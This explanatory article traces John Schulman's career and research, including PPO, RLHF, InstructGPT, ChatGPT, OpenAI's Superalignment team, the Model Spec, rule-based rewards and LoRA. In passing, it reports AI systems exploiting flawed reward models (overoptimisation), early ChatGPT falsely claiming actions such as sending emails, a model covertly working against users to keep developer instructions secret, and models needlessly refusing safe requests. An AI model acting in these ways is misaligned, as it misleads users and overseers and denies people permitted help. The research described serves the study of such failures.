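# John Schulman's path from OpenAI to Anthropic to Thinking Machines Lab

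## What did John Schulman build at OpenAI before 2024?

John Schulman is an AI researcher who cofounded OpenAI in December 2015 and led the team that developed its chatbot ChatGPT, released in November 2022. In May 2024 he took over OpenAI's research on alignment, which aims to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. He left in August 2024 for Anthropic, a rival AI company, and in February 2025 became chief scientist of Thinking Machines Lab, a start-up. His technical reputation rests mostly on his earlier work on methods for reinforcement learning (RL), which is training by trial and reward, and on applying those methods to language models.

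Schulman studied physics at the California Institute of Technology and came to UC Berkeley for a doctorate in neuroscience. He told Kara Manke of UC Berkeley that a laboratory rotation with the roboticist Pieter Abbeel led him to switch to electrical engineering and computer sciences. In one early project, he tried to make a two-armed robot tie knots, with surgical stitching in mind. Each demonstration needed so much engineering that he began to doubt the methods could ever do anything sophisticated in the real world. Deep learning, which trains large neural networks on a lot of data, was then producing good results in computer vision, and Schulman concluded that reinforcement learning (RL) was the way to bring it to robots.

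OpenAI began before Schulman finished his doctorate. The founding announcement, which the Future of Life Institute reproduced, described a non-profit that would publish its research and share its patents. It listed Schulman among seven founding members alongside the research director, Ilya Sutskever, and the chief technology officer, Greg Brockman. Schulman told Manke that talk of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he loosely defined as AI that matches or exceeds people in every area, seemed crazy at the time, and that he wanted to work somewhere it was acceptable. In a December 2025 interview that daily.dev summarises, he recalled the early OpenAI as a ragtag organisation with several failed projects, including Universe, software meant to let AI agents practise on games and websites.

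### Pre-training, post-training and RL

Developers train a chatbot in two stages. In the first, pre-training, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a large body of web pages and code. In a May 2024 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *John Schulman (OpenAI Cofounder)*, Schulman said that a pre-trained model can generate text resembling almost any page on the web and that it assigns well-calibrated probabilities to the next token. But it makes a poor assistant. For example, it may respond to a question with more questions.

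Post-training is the later stage that turns such a model into an assistant with chosen behaviour. It narrows the range of output and changes the objective from imitating text to producing answers that people find useful.

RL is one post-training method, though researchers first used it on games and robots. It trains a policy, a neural network that gives each possible action a probability depending on the situation. After the policy acts and receives a reward, the algorithm makes the actions that earned more reward more likely. An action can be a movement of a robot's joints or a language model's next token. For language models, the reward often comes only once, when the answer is complete.

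### Proximal policy optimization

The standard policy gradient methods of the mid-2010s made one small change to the policy per batch of experience and then threw the data away, which was wasteful. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) pointed out in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* that making several changes from the same batch often led to destructively large updates. The batch records how the old policy performed, so it becomes a poor guide once the new policy differs too much from the old one.

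Proximal policy optimization (PPO), which Schulman developed with Filip Wolski, Prafulla Dhariwal, Alec Radford and Oleg Klimov at OpenAI, makes it practical to use a batch several times. One round goes like this:

1. Run the current policy, usually in many parallel copies, and record the situations, actions and rewards.
2. For each action, estimate the advantage A, meaning how much better the action did than expected. The expectation comes from a value function, a second learned estimate of how much reward a situation usually leads to.
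3. Make several passes over the batch, adjusting the policy's weights to raise the objective below.
4. Discard the batch, take the adjusted policy as the new starting point, and repeat.

The objective is the mean, over all actions in the batch, of

min( r·A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A )

Here r is the probability of the action under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one, so every r starts at 1. The clip function leaves r unchanged if it is between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, and otherwise replaces it with the nearer limit. With ε = 0.2, the limits are 0.8 and 1.2.

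If an action went well (A = +1) and the update has already made it 1.5 times as likely (r = 1.5), the unclipped term is 1.5 and the clipped term is 1.2. The objective takes the minimum, 1.2, which stays the same however much further r rises, so raising r further gains nothing. If the action went badly (A = −1) but its probability has still risen by the same amount, the terms are −1.5 and −1.2, and the minimum is −1.5. The clip has no effect here, so the full correction pulls the probability back down. The objective is deliberately pessimistic. Past the edge of the band, it leaves out changes that would make the policy look better but includes those that make it look worse. This removes the incentive to move r outside the band but doesn't prevent r from leaving it.

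Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015) developed trust region policy optimization (TRPO) at Berkeley and described it in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*. Each TRPO update improves the policy as much as possible while keeping its KL divergence from the old policy (a measure of how much two probability distributions differ) under a fixed limit. PPO replaces this constraint with a limit built into the objective, so it can use ordinary gradient methods instead of second-order mathematics.

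Tests on seven simulated robotics tasks supported the clip fairly clearly. With scores scaled so that a random policy got 0 and the best result 1, the clipped objective averaged 0.82 at ε = 0.2. The best version with a KL penalty instead of the clip averaged 0.74, and the version with neither averaged −0.39, worse than random. Results on 49 Atari games were more mixed. PPO won 30 games on average reward over the whole of training, but on the last 100 episodes ACER, a more complicated algorithm, won 28 to PPO's 19. The case for PPO was its fast learning and simplicity more than its final scores. That was enough for OpenAI, which made PPO its default RL algorithm, according to a company blog post quoted in the survey *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018). Value functions, which are part of PPO's design, had become unpopular in RL by the December 2025 interview, in which Schulman discussed why.

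### Learning a reward from people's choices

PPO needs a reward, but nobody can write a formula for how helpful an answer is. So reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) gets the reward from a model trained on people's choices between answers.

Schulman told Manke that the first version of RLHF resembling current practice came from *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), a paper by Christiano, Leike and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind. Schulman was not an author, but the robotics experiments used TRPO, an RL algorithm from his earlier work. Christiano and colleagues credited earlier research on learning from human ratings and rankings, and described their own contribution as scaling it up to deep RL. In their experiments, people watched pairs of one- or two-second clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game and picked the better one. About an hour of this was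 enough to train behaviours such as a backflip, for which it was unclear how to write a reward by hand.

For a language model the procedure has three parts. People first compare answers to the same prompt. Developers then train a reward model to give every answer a score, in such a way that the difference between two scores predicts the choice:

P(first answer preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s₁ − s₂))

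This is the logistic function. Equal scores mean a 50% chance, a difference of 1 means about 73%, and a difference of 2 about 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make people's choices as probable as possible. In the last part, RL changes the language model to increase its answers' scores minus a penalty that grows with the KL divergence from the starting model. The penalty is there because the reward model learned from a limited range of answers, and its scores become less reliable outside that range.

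In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied this to GPT-3, the large language model OpenAI had introduced in 2020. They hired 40 contractors, who wrote example answers for the model to imitate and then ranked its outputs. The team then used PPO to train the model to give answers the contractors would rank highly, and called the result InstructGPT. The contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (adjustable weights) to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. On tasks where the answer should use only the supplied text, the rate of invented information fell from 41% to 21%. Ouyang and colleagues cautioned that they had aligned the model to the preferences of a particular group of contractors and researchers, not to human values at large. The project belonged to OpenAI's Alignment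 team under Ryan Lowe and Jan Leike, and Schulman was one of 20 authors.

### When training pushes too hard on the reward

A reward model only approximates human judgement, so a policy optimized hard enough against it will exploit its errors. Researchers had often seen this happen, but measuring it takes many human labels. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) avoided this problem by using a model in place of the human labellers.

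Gao and colleagues used a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model from the InstructGPT work in place of human judges. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels. They then optimised a language model against a proxy, using either PPO or best-of-n sampling, and tracked the gold score. Best-of-n sampling draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. With both methods, the gold score rose at first and then fell, even as the proxy score kept climbing.

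Write d for the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised model and the starting one. Two curves fitted the gold score R:

- best-of-n: R = d(α − β·d)
- RL: R = d(α − β·log d)

The constant α governs the early gain, and β governs how fast the proxy's flaws reduce it. For best-of-n, the true score peaks at d = α/2β, and at twice that distance the whole gain is gone. For RL, the peak is at d = e^(α/β − 1). Larger proxies had a smaller β, so they could be optimised further before the true score began to fall. Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-n curve from data up to n = 1,000, then tested its predictions up to n = 60,000.

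Gao and colleagues also found that a language model five times larger gained less from the optimisation and over-optimised by about the same amount. Adding an explicit KL penalty had an effect similar to stopping early and did not improve the gold score at a given KL distance, although they warned that this result could depend heavily on their settings.

Gao and colleagues attributed the downturn to optimisation pushing answers outside the range of the proxy's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy will reward length well past the point where it helps. The study could not measure the further gap between what raters choose and what people actually want, because the gold judge was itself a model. The systems were also too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and Gao and colleagues advised caution about extending the curves to systems that could.

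Later work has mostly supported the pattern and clarified the role of data. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found over-optimisation in methods that train on comparisons without a separate reward model, and the 2022 RL curve also fitted those results. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) found that the attainable gain grows roughly with the square root of either the KL budget or the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever is smaller. By that rule, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the limit set by data by a factor of only about 1.4. They also suggested partial remedies, such as combining several reward models or scoring pessimistically.

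### The route to ChatGPT

Schulman came to language models fairly late. He told Patel that GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, had not fully persuaded him, and that he shifted his and his team's work to language models only after GPT-3. He described this to Manke as jumping on the bandwagon.

The change led to WebGPT, a version of GPT-3 that answered questions using a text-only web browser. It issued commands to search, follow links and quote passages, then wrote an answer with references. Schulman co-led the project with Reiichiro Nakano, Jacob Hilton and Suchir Balaji. For *WebGPT* (2021), Nakano, Hilton and colleagues collected about 6,000 demonstrations of people using the browser and 21,500 comparisons between answers. Human judges preferred the best model's answers to the demonstrators' answers 56% of the time, and to the top-voted Reddit answers 69% of the time.

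WebGPT gained more from best-of-64 sampling than from PPO. Judges preferred the best-of-64 version to a model that only imitated the demonstrations 68% of the time, and the PPO version 58% of the time. Combining the two methods added little. Nakano and colleagues suspected that over-optimisation of the reward model was one reason, about a year before Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured the effect.

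Schulman gave Patel the fullest available account of what followed, though it is one participant's memory. People who ask questions want to ask follow-up questions, so the next version had to be conversational. His team built it on GPT-3.5, which finished training at the beginning of 2022, and soon noticed that it was good at helping with code. They played down browsing because the model already knew so much. Chat was still a side project, and OpenAI's main RL effort was the instruction-following models it offered to developers. When GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, its first fine-tuned versions used the instruction-following work. They were impressive but unreliable, and for a while people forgot about chat.

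The team then developed the chat model further and combined the instruction and conversation training data. Schulman thought chat had an advantage partly because labellers could understand the task more easily. "Complete this text in a helpful way" is a vague assignment, but most people have some idea of how a helpful robot should behave, so the examples were more consistent and so was the model. The launch post by OpenAI (2022) matches this account on the main points. Trainers wrote conversations in which they played both the user and the assistant, and OpenAI mixed these with the InstructGPT data, then ran several rounds of reward modelling and PPO.

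Early versions of the assistant tended to claim they had done things they could not do, such as sending an email. The team wrote a few examples in which the assistant explained that it lacked the ability. Schulman recalled "something like 30 examples" but was not sure of the exact number. These were enough to correct the problem, even mixed in with all the other training data, and the behaviour carried over to abilities the examples never mentioned. No published experiment supports the number, but the story fits Schulman's wider view that a strong pre-trained model needs only a little data to learn a new behaviour.

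Nobody at OpenAI expected much of ChatGPT's release. Schulman told Manke that 30 or 40 friends and relatives had tried the chatbot and basically liked it, though none had raved about it, and that colleagues were already excited about the much stronger GPT-4. He attributed the public response to ease of use, somewhat fewer fabrications, and people showing one another what it could do. In its post, OpenAI acknowledged faults including excessive length and stock phrases, which it blamed partly on over-optimisation, citing the paper by Gao, Schulman and Hilton. The post's acknowledgements list more than 80 people, with Schulman's name first.

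In 2024 Schulman told Patel that an outsider able to fine-tune GPT-3.5 could have come fairly close to ChatGPT, with several rounds of training rather than one pass over human-written examples. By December 2025 he was making a stronger claim. TeamDay's *John Schulman* quotes him as saying that "a few people" with full hindsight could have reached the level of GPT-3.5 in 2018 or 2019, and as mentioning nanoGPT, a compact language-model program written by one person. That claim depends heavily on hindsight, because a team in 2019 would have had to know that scaling up pre-training would work so well, and Schulman has said he was not yet sure of that himself.

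## How did Schulman come to lead alignment at OpenAI, and why did the move to Anthropic follow?

In spring 2024, Schulman led post-training for OpenAI's commercial models. A separate team, Superalignment, worked on how to control future systems smarter than people. After its two leaders resigned in mid-May, OpenAI put Schulman in charge of alignment research.

### The end of Superalignment

In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI explained that it wanted such a team because people will not be able to reliably judge systems much smarter than themselves, so RLHF will not be enough to align those systems. Ilya Sutskever and the alignment researcher Jan Leike had four years to find a better method. They planned to build an automated alignment researcher about as capable as a person, then use vast amounts of computing power to scale up its work. They would also use AI models to help people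 evaluate other models, and deliberately train misaligned models to check that their methods detected the misalignment.

OpenAI promised the effort 20% of the compute it had secured by July 2023, spread over four years. In *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, a Fortune article, Kahn (2024) cites about half a dozen people familiar with the team's work who said its allocation never came close to that. They also said OpenAI's leaders routinely refused its requests for extra chips between quarterly budgets. One of them said the company had never explained whether the 20% meant 5% a year, or very little for three years and most of it in the fourth. If it meant the latter, OpenAI still had time to keep its promise when it was disbanding the team in May 2024. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment.

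Five of Kahn's sources said the team's access to compute got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever and other board members fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, who returned within days after a staff revolt. But another said the team had been short of compute from the beginning. Sutskever never came back to work after Altman's return, and the sources said nobody else on the team had the standing to win arguments over compute.

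Sutskever announced his resignation on 14 May 2024, and Leike resigned shortly afterwards. Sutskever wrote that he was confident OpenAI would build AGI that was safe and beneficial. Leike was much less confident, and posted on 17 May that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about priorities for quite some time and had reached a breaking point. *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) quotes his complaint that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". He also said his team had sometimes struggled for compute. *Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resign from OpenAI*, a forum post that tracked the events, includes further extracts in which Leike said he wanted OpenAI to put much more of its effort into preparing for the next generations of models, including their security, monitoring and alignment.

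The same day, OpenAI said in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Dissolves High-Profile Safety Team After Chief Scientist Sutskever’s Exit* (2024) that it would integrate the group more deeply across its research instead of keeping a standalone team, and that Schulman would be the scientific lead for alignment work. His interview with Patel had come out two days earlier. About 25 people remained on Superalignment, according to Kahn, and OpenAI reassigned them within the company. Schulman therefore took over alignment without the separate team that Sutskever and Leike had led.

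Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, thanked Leike publicly and called for a tight feedback loop, rigorous testing and "harmony of safety and capabilities". Kahn read this as a shift towards testing models under development and away from theoretical work on controlling much stronger ones. Schulman had spent the previous years training models that people used, which suited that approach, but OpenAI gave no reason for choosing him.

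On 28 May OpenAI (2024) announced a Safety and Security Committee and listed Schulman among its members as Head of Alignment Science. Four directors, including Altman, led the committee, and five of the company's technical and policy experts also sat on it. Its first job was to review OpenAI's processes and safeguards over 90 days and make recommendations to the full board. Schulman announced his departure before that period ended in late August.

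### The Model Spec

By the time of his appointment, Schulman had already helped start a more practical alignment project, the Model Spec, which is a public document on how OpenAI's models should behave. OpenAI released the first draft on 8 May 2024. Jason Wolfe, an alignment researcher at OpenAI, said on the OpenAI Podcast's *Inside the Model Spec* (2026) that Schulman and Joanne Jang, then head of model behaviour, decided to start the project and to make the document public for transparency. Wolfe joined them soon afterwards and helped write the original version.

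Wolfe had come to a similar idea independently, because of a weakness in RLHF. It is hard to tell from the human choices what they are teaching the model, and a company that changes a policy has to collect the choices again. A written policy is easier to read and change. Schulman told Patel that reward models pick up subtleties that would be hard to put in an instruction manual. But he guessed that developers could distil most of what a big set of comparisons captures into a shorter but still "decently long" document with plenty of examples.

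Schulman described four groups whose interests the document weighs:

- the end user, who is typing into ChatGPT or another app
- the developer, who builds an app on OpenAI's models and may have users of their own
- OpenAI, which does not want its models to expose it to legal risk
- the rest of humanity, including people who never use the models

Schulman said the stakeholders were not necessarily listed in order of priority, and that the model itself might someday be one too. The default is to follow the instructions of the user and the developer. When this interferes with other people's happiness or way of life, OpenAI has to block some uses. Schulman mostly wanted models to be an extension of people's will, and did not want OpenAI to be paternalistic or impose its opinions.

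OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024) divided the Spec's first draft into broad objectives, firm rules and default behaviours, with worked examples of difficult cases. If a developer tells the model to act as a maths tutor and give only hints, a pupil can't get the full solution by telling it to ignore those instructions, because the developer's take precedence. The model should refuse to help someone get away with shoplifting, but it should tell a shop owner which methods to look out for. A thief could pretend to own a shop, but OpenAI accepted this risk and classed it as human misuse, which it would deal with through its usage policies.

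At first OpenAI planned to use the Spec to guide the researchers and trainers working on RLHF, and to explore whether models could learn from it directly. By March 2026 the document had grown to about 100 pages, and Wolfe said OpenAI was training its reasoning models directly on some of the Spec's policies. He also said the company had corrected a mistake in earlier versions, which told models to keep a developer's instructions confidential by default. In controlled tests, a model trying both to obey those instructions and to keep them secret might work covertly against the user's request. OpenAI now ranks honesty above confidentiality.

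### Rule-based rewards

*Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) tested a way to apply a written policy in training by putting detailed rules directly into the reward. Schulman was ninth of the ten authors, all at OpenAI. Tong Mu and Alec Helyar shared the lead, so the paper is evidence that Schulman took part but not that he directed the work.

The problem arose partly because people who rate answers to sensitive requests without precise instructions fall back on their own judgement. In one experiment, some raters preferred answers about self-harm that gave the number of a US suicide hotline, which doesn't help users in other countries. Other raters may reward excessive caution or a judgemental tone. Fixing this often means collecting new ratings.

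Mu and colleagues replaced most of these ratings with the following procedure:

1. Decide which kind of answer each request should get. The model should either comply, refuse briefly, or refuse with more care, for example by acknowledging the feelings of someone who asks about self-harm.
2. Split the description of a good answer into statements that are either true or false, such as "contains a short apology", "states an inability to comply" and "contains judgemental language". Rules then rank the combinations. For a request the model should refuse, a polite refusal ranks above a judgemental one, and both rank above giving the disallowed content.
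3. Ask a language model, the grader, whether each statement is true of an answer. The probability it assigns to "yes" gives a number φ between 0 and 1. A few further numbers estimate how likely the answer as a whole is to be ideal, less good or unacceptable.
4. Multiply each number by a weight w and add the results to the score from an ordinary reward model, which people's ratings have taught only about helpfulness.

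The total reward for an answer is

R = R_helpful + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + w_Nφ_N

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the helpfulness model gives 3 points to useful criminal advice and 1 to a polite refusal. If the rules subtract 4 for complying with such a request and add 1 for refusing, the totals become −1 and 2, so PPO will train the model towards the refusal.

Mu and colleagues did not choose the weights by hand. They had a model write four answers of different quality to each of about 6,700 prompts, then fitted the weights so that better answers scored higher. For each pair, the loss (the quantity the fitting tries to reduce) was

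max(0, 1 + R(worse) − R(better))

The loss is zero when the better answer leads by at least 1 point, 0.6 when it leads by only 0.4, and above 1 when it trails. Each kind of answer has only about 20 weights, so the fitting takes a couple of minutes on a laptop. People still had to label 518 answers, which the researchers used to improve the grader's instructions.

In the main test, the researchers judged answers without knowing which model had written them. They compared a model trained only for helpfulness, one also trained on people's safety ratings, and one trained with the rule-based rewards.

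| Training | Answers free of disallowed content | Safe requests not refused | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| With human safety ratings | 100% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| With rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two percentages, so it is high only when both are high. The model trained with the rules scored clearly higher than the one trained on human ratings, almost entirely because it refused fewer safe requests. It beat the model trained for helpfulness alone by only 1.3 points, with standard errors of 0.7 to 0.8 on each score. That gap was much larger on 790 unsafe prompts from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. The helpfulness-only model's answers were free of disallowed content 69.3% of the time, compared with 96.0% for the rules and 99.8% for human ratings. A company that cared much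 more about preventing unsafe answers than about needless refusals might still prefer the human ratings.

The comparison also depends on how well the team built its human baseline. The first version refused every safe request in the evaluation because its data had too few examples of bad refusals, and the researchers had to fix the data. The rules, in turn, needed a capable grader. The largest grader was 94% accurate on the hand-labelled answers, but the smallest was only 44% accurate.

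Mu and colleagues designed the method for policies that people can specify precisely and check. It makes today's models easier to steer, but it does not address the problem OpenAI had assigned to Superalignment, which involved answers that people cannot judge. Schulman told Patel that current methods might not be enough for higher-stakes uses.

### Why Schulman left OpenAI

In early August 2024, Schulman posted on X a note he had sent to his colleagues, in which he gave two reasons for leaving and ruled out a third. *OpenAI cofounder John Schulman is joining Mira Murati’s startup after brief stint* (Goldman, 2025) later quoted the note's main passages.

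He wrote that he wanted to "deepen my focus on AI alignment", and that at Anthropic he could work alongside people deeply engaged with the topics that interested him most. This reason is slightly odd, since he already led alignment research at OpenAI. A likely explanation is that he also had other duties. Later in the note, Wccftech quoted him assuring colleagues that post-training was "in good hands", so he had probably kept some responsibility for it. Choosing Anthropic fits his stated reason, since Leike had gone there in May to lead alignment work.

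He also wanted to return to hands-on technical work. That is plausible, since by then he led a research area and sat on a board committee, but there is no public record of how he divided his time.

Schulman then denied that he was leaving because of a lack of support for alignment research, and said that OpenAI's leaders had been "very committed to investing in this area". This is hard to reconcile with what Leike had said in May. Both could be right if conditions improved after Leike left, or if a cofounder found it easier to get resources. Public praise from any departing employee warrants some caution, because Kahn had reported in May that OpenAI's exit agreements allowed the company to take back vested equity from people who criticised it. Altman said OpenAI had never done so and was changing the agreements. It is not public whether Schulman signed one. Such an agreement could explain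 why someone kept quiet about a grievance, but it would not require them to offer praise.

Others saw the departure as part of a wider loss of safety staff. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at OpenAI, said in *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 26 August 2024) that about 30 people there had been working on AGI safety and only about 16 remained. The article listed Schulman among those who had left. Kokotajlo thought people were "individually giving up" as the company focused more on products, and suspected that many shared his view that OpenAI was not ready for AGI.

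The numbers are good evidence that safety researchers were leaving, but they are little help in explaining why Schulman left. Kokotajlo had left in April, before Schulman took over alignment, and could not say why each person left. People outside safety were leaving too, including Peter Deng, a vice-president for consumer products, who left at the same time as Schulman.

Later in 2024, the Wall Street Journal reported, according to Beebom's summary, that Schulman was disappointed that OpenAI had failed to bring Sutskever back, and frustrated by internal conflicts and the company's departure from its original mission. This does not directly contradict Schulman's note, in which he denied only that alignment lacked support. Unlike the note, however, the report is other people's account of what he felt. The evidence indicates that he really wanted to do alignment research, and discontent may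 also have contributed to his move.

It is unclear who succeeded Schulman as Head of Alignment Science. In September 2024 Altman announced a mission alignment team under Joshua Achiam, one of Schulman's co-authors on rule-based rewards, but it was meant to promote OpenAI's mission of making AGI benefit everyone. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* later reported that the company had moved the team's seven employees to other teams and made Achiam its "chief futurist".

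### The months at Anthropic

Much less is known about Schulman's work at Anthropic than at OpenAI. He joined Anthropic to do alignment research, but neither he nor the company named a project or a paper when he left. In his farewell post he thanked "Jared, Jan and Dario", presumably chief science officer Jared Kaplan, Jan Leike, and chief executive Dario Amodei, which suggests he worked with Leike.

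Anthropic confirmed on 5 February 2025 that Schulman had left, about six months after he announced his move there. Kaplan told Reuters for *John Schulman leaves AI startup Anthropic* (2025) that the company was sad to see him go but fully supported his decision "to pursue new opportunities". Schulman had not yet given a reason in public. He then posted that leaving had not been easy, but that he had decided to take another opportunity he found extremely compelling and would share more details in the coming weeks. The Decoder's *OpenAI co-founder John Schulman's brief stint at Anthropic comes to an end* quoted his praise for his colleagues and the "stimulating research environment".

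On 6 February two people told Goldman that the opportunity was a start-up, soon named Thinking Machines Lab, founded by Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer. Kahn's sources had linked Murati, among other executives, to the decisions to refuse Superalignment extra compute. Schulman's willingness to work for her is weak evidence that he meant what he wrote in August and did not leave OpenAI over its treatment of alignment research.

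In their statements, neither Schulman nor Anthropic explained why he left after only half a year, though he had chosen the company for its alignment researchers. Nobody involved reported a dispute. Schulman described the new job only as a compelling opportunity, and he did not say whether he had finished, handed over or dropped the work he had gone to Anthropic to do.

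## What has Schulman done at Thinking Machines Lab?

Mira Murati announced Thinking Machines Lab in February 2025, with Schulman as chief scientist. The encyclopedia entry *Thinking Machines Lab* puts the initial staff at about 30 researchers and engineers, hired from competitors such as OpenAI, Meta and Mistral. On its website, the lab complained that a few top labs held most of the knowledge of how to train advanced AI, and that people found the resulting systems hard to adapt to their own needs and values. It set out to make AI easier to understand and customise. In July 2025 it raised about $2 billion in seed funding at a valuation of about $12 billion. The Information's *Thinking Machines Lab In Talks to Raise Billions* later reported that the lab was in talks to raise at least $1 billion more, at a valuation of at least $40 billion.

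Several of the founders have since left. Andrew Tulloch went to Meta in 2025, and Barret Zoph and Luke Metz returned to OpenAI in January 2026, but Schulman stayed. In September 2026, Patel interviewed him and two other researchers from what Patel called the "openish companies" for *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026). Patel's introduction does not give Schulman's job title.

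### LoRA Without Regret

The clearest example of Schulman's own technical work at Thinking Machines Lab is *LoRA Without Regret*, a September 2025 article on which he is lead author. It concerns how much of a model developers need to change during post-training. Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight and usually takes about ten times as many chips as running the model, because the training software stores several extra numbers for each weight. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a method from 2021, keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small addition to them.

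Most of a language model's weights sit in large matrices (grids of numbers). LoRA replaces each matrix W with

W′ = W + (α/r)·B·A

Suppose W is 4,096 by 4,096, with 16.8 million weights, and the rank r is 16. Then A is 16 by 4,096 and B is 4,096 by 16. Their product BA is the same size as W, so the two can be added, but A and B contain only 65,536 numbers each. That makes 131,072 numbers to train, 1/128 as many as in W. In general, the count is r times the sum of W's input and output widths.

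The saving limits how the model can change. A reduces the 4,096 inputs to 16 numbers and B expands those into 4,096 outputs, so the change can have only 16 independent directions. B starts at zero, so the model initially behaves exactly as before. The constant α scales the change, and dividing α by r keeps the best learning rate (the size of each training step) roughly the same at every rank.

Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024) had given reason to think this restriction would hurt performance. In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, they found that full fine-tuning makes changes with a rank 10 to 100 times higher than typical LoRA settings allow, and suggested this might explain some of LoRA's weaker results. Schulman's team tried ranks from 1 to 512 on Llama 3 and Qwen3 models and searched for the best learning rate in every condition. LoRA's best rate turned out to be about ten times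 that of full fine-tuning, so using the same rate for both would have put one at a disadvantage.

In supervised training, where the model imitates example answers, high-rank LoRA and full fine-tuning learned at nearly the same pace on two datasets, one for following instructions and one for reasoning. Low-rank versions kept up at first and then slowed down as they ran out of capacity. LoRA fell behind under these conditions:

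- The dataset held more information than the added weights could absorb. This is common in pre-training but less so in post-training.
- Each update used a large batch of examples. A higher rank did not close this gap, although both methods worked best with small batches anyway.
- The team applied LoRA only to the attention layers, which move information between tokens, and left out the feed-forward layers, which contain most of the weights. Attention-only LoRA with 0.25 billion trainable weights did worse than feed-forward-only LoRA with 0.24 billion, so the number of weights does not explain the difference.

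The RL result was more striking. On maths problems, with a reward for the correct answer, LoRA matched full fine-tuning even at rank 1.

Schulman's team had expected something like this, because RL gives a model very little information per attempt. In supervised training, every token of an example can teach the model something. In policy gradient RL, a whole answer, perhaps thousands of tokens long, earns a single reward. The update is

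G = S·Adv

where S is the change in the weights that would make the answer more likely, and Adv is the answer's advantage, as in PPO. S depends only on the model and what it wrote, so everything new about the reward has to come through Adv. If Adv can take K distinguishable values, it carries at most log₂ K bits. For a simple right-or-wrong signal that is 1 bit, however long the answer.

One experiment used about 10,000 problems with 32 attempts at each, so by this count the model had at most about 320,000 bits to learn. The model had 8 billion parameters, and a rank-1 addition to it already contains about 3 million trainable weights. Earlier research found that networks can store roughly 2 bits per weight.

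The argument shows that there is enough capacity, but not that training will find the right weights. Showing that takes experiments, and all the RL experiments used maths problems with checkable answers. The argument also applies only to methods that learn from one reward at the end. An algorithm that also learned to predict its environment could learn much more from each attempt.

LoRA also saves computation. For an N by N matrix, a training pass takes 3N² multiplications with full fine-tuning and 2N² + 6Nr with LoRA, or about 67% as many in the example above. An independent project, mlsquare's *Reproducing LoRA without Regret*, also found that LoRA matched full fine-tuning on a smaller Qwen3 model, with the same tenfold difference in learning rates. It used small datasets, so it supports the main result but does not test where LoRA runs out of capacity.

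### Tinker and the 2025 remarks on research

The company's first product, Tinker, is a fine-tuning service that puts these findings to use. The company announced it on 1 October 2025. Customers write the training program and run it on their own computers. They choose the data, the loss function and the order of the steps, and can define their own rewards. The program sends Tinker instructions to compute an update, apply it, produce sample answers or save the result. Thinking Machines Lab runs the chips. According to Contrary Research's *Thinking Machines Lab*, the service handles scheduling, keeps the machines synchronised and recovers from failures.

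LoRA makes this cheaper because customers can share the same base model. Each customer has a separate small set of added weights, and one server can hold many such sets in memory. Mantic, a forecasting company, has used Tinker since its launch to train models to predict world events, as it explains in Thinking Machines Lab's *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)*.

In the December 2025 interview, Schulman said that value functions, which PPO uses to reduce random noise in its updates, did not seem to help much on the tasks people currently use for RL with language models. He was not sure why, and expected them to return at some point. The team did not use a value function in its LoRA experiments. Instead, it sampled several answers to each problem and subtracted the group's average reward from each answer's reward.

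Schulman expected several methods to work together in continual learning, where a model keeps learning after its release. Putting information in the model's context (the text available to it while answering) is hard to beat over short periods, while updating its weights, including with LoRA, should become more useful over longer ones. He had also seen different styles of managing a research group succeed. Some managers wrote code and gave detailed technical feedback, while others acted mainly as a sounding board, which suits experienced people doing exploratory work.

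### The Inkling models

On 15 July 2026 Thinking Machines Lab released Inkling, the first large model it had trained from scratch. Inkling is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through a few of its many sub-networks, so it uses only 41 billion of its 975 billion parameters for each token. The company pre-trained it on 45 trillion tokens of text, images, audio and video. It then post-trained Inkling, first on synthetic examples from other open models, including Kimi K2.5 from the Chinese lab Moonshot, and then using RL with more than 30 million attempts.

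The company said Inkling was "not the strongest overall model available today". Inkling scored 77.6% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, compared with 95.0% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reported that the company was concentrating on customisation instead of beating its larger rivals on benchmarks.

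| Model | Release in 2026 | Total parameters | Active per token | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inkling | 15 July | 975 billion | 41 billion | Open |
| Inkling-Small | 30 July | 276 billion | 12 billion | Open |
| Inkling 2 Small | 5 November | 594 billion | 17 billion | Closed at launch |
| Inkling 2 Mini | 20 November | 26.4 billion | 3.4 billion | Open |

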